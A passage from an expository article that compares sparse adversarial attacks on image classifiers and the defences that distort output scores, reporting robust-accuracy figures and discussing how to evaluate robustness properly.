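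CornerSearch may also have overstated the robustness of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 model, which it left with 46.0% robust accuracy. On Zhong and Liu's version, which used a different network and pixel budget, CornerSearch left 16.5%, more than five times as much as Sparse-RS.

Training on Sparse-PGD examples worked much better. Zhong and Liu ran the attack for only 20 iterations per batch and adapted it in three ways. They chose between the projected and unprojected versions at random for each batch, set a larger pixel budget than in the tests, and waited until the support had stayed unchanged for 10 iterations, instead of 3, before drawing new random scores. With so few iterations, frequent new starts would leave little time to improve any one set of pixels.

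Under Sparse-AutoAttack, the TRADES version kept 61.7% accuracy and the plain version kept 36.2%, both far above the 16.9% of the best model trained under another bound. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.8% for the TRADES version, 84.5% for the plain version and 93.9% for the normally trained model.

But these models are also where gradient attacks fall furthest behind. On the plain version, Sparse-RS left 36.2%, while neither version of Sparse-PGD left less than 75%. The training procedure helps explain this. Zhong and Liu could not train on Sparse-RS, because 20 queries are too few for it to find strong perturbations, so they trained only on examples from a gradient attack. The model learned to resist that attack more than others.

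They describe Sparse-RS's lead on the l-infinity and l0 models as gradient masking and attribute it to the projection onto the sparse set. This explanation concerns the attack and the pixel budget as much as the model, whereas gradient masking usually means that the model's own gradients are uninformative.

Their tests with other perturbation shapes support the broader view. On the TRADES model, Sparse-RS was much stronger than Sparse-PGD when the attacks could change 20 scattered pixels. The projected version of Sparse-PGD was stronger when they could change one row of the image, reducing robust accuracy to 54.6%, compared with 83.1% for Sparse-RS. With one 5 by 5 patch, the figures were 26.7% and 56.4%. The model's weights were the same in all three tests, so its gradients still carried useful information. The gradient attack could not use this information well only when it had to choose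 scattered pixels, the kind of perturbation on which the model had trained.

Another gradient attack can also expose this kind of resistance. On ImageNet-100, with a budget of 200 pixels, the model trained on Sparse-PGD examples kept 78.0% accuracy against the projected version of Sparse-PGD and 77.8% against the unprojected one. SAIF, which is much weaker than Sparse-PGD on most CIFAR-10 models, reduced accuracy to 69.0%. This result is an exception to Zhong and Liu's claim that Sparse-PGD always performs best among the white-box attacks. An evaluator who tests a model with the attack used to train it should therefore add both a different gradient attack and a black-box attack.

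### What each part of Sparse-AutoAttack adds

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack fools the model on an image, the later attacks skip it. The order affects the running time but should hardly affect the result, since an image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

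On the l-infinity models, adding both versions of Sparse-PGD to Sparse-RS lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. On the l2 and l1 models, robust accuracy under the combination was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than under the best single attack. These gains are small, but they show that the attacks fail on different images. On the l1 model in the table, for example, Sparse-PGD alone was about seven points stronger than Sparse-RS, yet combining all three attacks lowered robust accuracy by another point.

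Sparse-RS accounted for nearly all the successful attacks on the models trained with Sparse-PGD. The plain version of these models classified 84.5% of clean images correctly. Projected Sparse-PGD fooled it on 8.6% of the test set and unprojected Sparse-PGD on 9.2%, so together they left at least 66.7% of the test set classified correctly. Adding Sparse-RS lowered this by at least 30.5 points, to 36.2%. The two gradient attacks added less than 0.1 point to what Sparse-RS found alone.

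A black-box attack can also miss weaknesses that a white-box attack finds. On traffic signs, with up to 600 pixels changed, a model trained on PGD_0 examples kept 37.6% accuracy against Sparse-RS, but both versions of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.0%. An evaluator who distrusted gradient attacks because of the MNIST results and ran only Sparse-RS would have badly overestimated this model's robustness.

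On the same signs, the model trained on Sparse-PGD examples kept 88.4% accuracy against Sparse-RS and 88.6% against projected Sparse-PGD, but 85.4% against the two combined. The two attacks were about equally strong but succeeded on partly different images.

Running all three attacks is practical. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the TRADES model, Sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes, about a fifth of PGD_0's time and about the same as the total for the three attacks run separately. Skipping images that an earlier attack had already fooled saved little time because the early attacks failed on most images.

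Even the combined result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Zhong and Liu report that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 iterations. This matters most for the models trained on Sparse-PGD, whose measured robustness depends almost entirely on how many queries Sparse-RS is allowed.

### Defences that distort the scores

An operator can also change the scores that the classifier returns without changing the classifier itself. *Random Logit Scaling* describes a defence that multiplies all the scores by the same random positive number m, with a new m for every query. In its tests, m ranges from 0.5 up to 10, 100 or 1,000. Because m is positive, the scores stay in the same order and the predicted label never changes.

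In the earlier example, a pixel swap lowers the margin from 2.8 to 2.4. If the defence draws m = 2 for the old image and m = 5 for the new one, the attacker sees margins of 5.6 and 12.0. Sparse-RS would reject the swap, even though it brought the image closer to being misclassified. With other draws, the search would accept a swap that raises the true margin.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses no randomness. For each query, the defence uses the model's gradients to slightly alter the output probabilities. The predicted label stays the same, but the altered scores lead the attacker away from the direction that would lower the margin. The paper tests several defences with BruSLeAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 1,000 queries per image.

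| Defence | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 235 |
| Random noise on the input | 82.9% | 221 |
| Random noise on the scores | 68.6% | 201 |
| AAA | 66.8% | 290 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 51.8% | 317 |
| Gradient confusion | 38.6% | 270 |

Gradient confusion roughly halved BruSLeAttack's success rate. This benefits a service that keeps its weights secret, but score-based attackers can adapt to a defence, as they can to the simplest version of AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), from 2022. That version divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one. With intervals of length 8, a true margin of 7 appears as 1 and a true margin of 5 appears as 3, so when the attacker lowers the margin from 7 to 5, it appears to rise. An attacker who knows this can accept higher values instead of lower ones.

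A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither rule works throughout. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attack it by switching between the two rules whenever the search stops making progress, which lowered the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces almost the same tactic and reports that it raised the success rate of Square Attack, a dense random search, from 45.8% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10.

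Fu and colleagues respond with a defence that breaks the relation between true and reported margins into many short pieces. With their example settings, true margins of 6, 5, 4.5 and 3.5 are reported as 6.6, 0.9, 5.55 and 1.35. An attacker who reaches the second image then rejects the third and fourth, because their reported margins are higher even though their true margins are lower. Reversing the rule does not solve the problem, because the reported margin sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the true margin falls.

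The main adaptive test of Random Logit Scaling repeats each query and averages the answers. With ten queries per step, this raised the success rate of Square Attack from 40.5% to 55.5% when the scaling factor m was at most 10, and from 36.3% to 42.5% when m could reach 1,000. However, averaging may not be the best attack on this defence. The paper assumes that the attacker receives the scaled scores and knows the rule but not m. Such an attacker could divide the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, which cancels m. If the true scores are 9.1, 6.3 and 4.3, the ratio is always 2.8/4.8, or 0.58. It falls to zero as the top two scores become equal, so a random search could try to minimise it.

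### More robust or harder to query

AAA, Random Logit Scaling, gradient confusion and the defence of Fu and colleagues are all designed to keep the predicted label, so they don't move the boundary between classes. If a change to 6 pixels fools the original model, the same change fools the defended one. The smallest successful perturbation and the success rate of the best possible attack therefore stay the same. BruSLeAttack's drop from 79.8% to 38.6% comes entirely from the search being harder.

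The two kinds of random noise in the table are exceptions, because both can change predicted labels. Without an attack, noise on the input lowered the model's accuracy by 1%, and noise on the scores lowered it by 0.6%. Noise on the input did not lower BruSLeAttack's success rate.

*Random Logit Scaling* and Javeri and colleagues list only score-based attacks in their experimental setups. Those attacks fit the threat they address, but a white-box result as well would clarify what kind of protection each defence provides. On Zhong and Liu's normally trained CIFAR-10 model, Sparse-PGD with a 20-pixel budget left 0.0% robust accuracy. Adding Random Logit Scaling would not change this result, because an attacker with the weights could ignore the scaling. On the l1-trained model, the same attack left 17.9%, because training had changed the classifier itself.

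The white-box attack must compute its loss from the scores before the defence scales them. With m = 500, a gap of 2.8 between the top two scores becomes 1,400. The second class's probability then rounds to zero in floating point, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. PGD_0 would have no gradient to follow, and the evaluator might mistake this effect of the scaling for robustness.

A decision-based attack can be used to check a defence without the weights. Both *Random Logit Scaling* and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defences do nothing against attackers who use only labels. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that such attackers need thousands of queries instead of dozens. For sparse attacks on small images, the difference can be much smaller. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, SparseEvo reached its median of 5 changed pixels after 200 queries. BruSLeAttack needed more queries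 than that on average for its successes against each of the three label-preserving defences, AAA, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion. SparseEvo would receive the same labels with these defences in place, so they would not slow it down.
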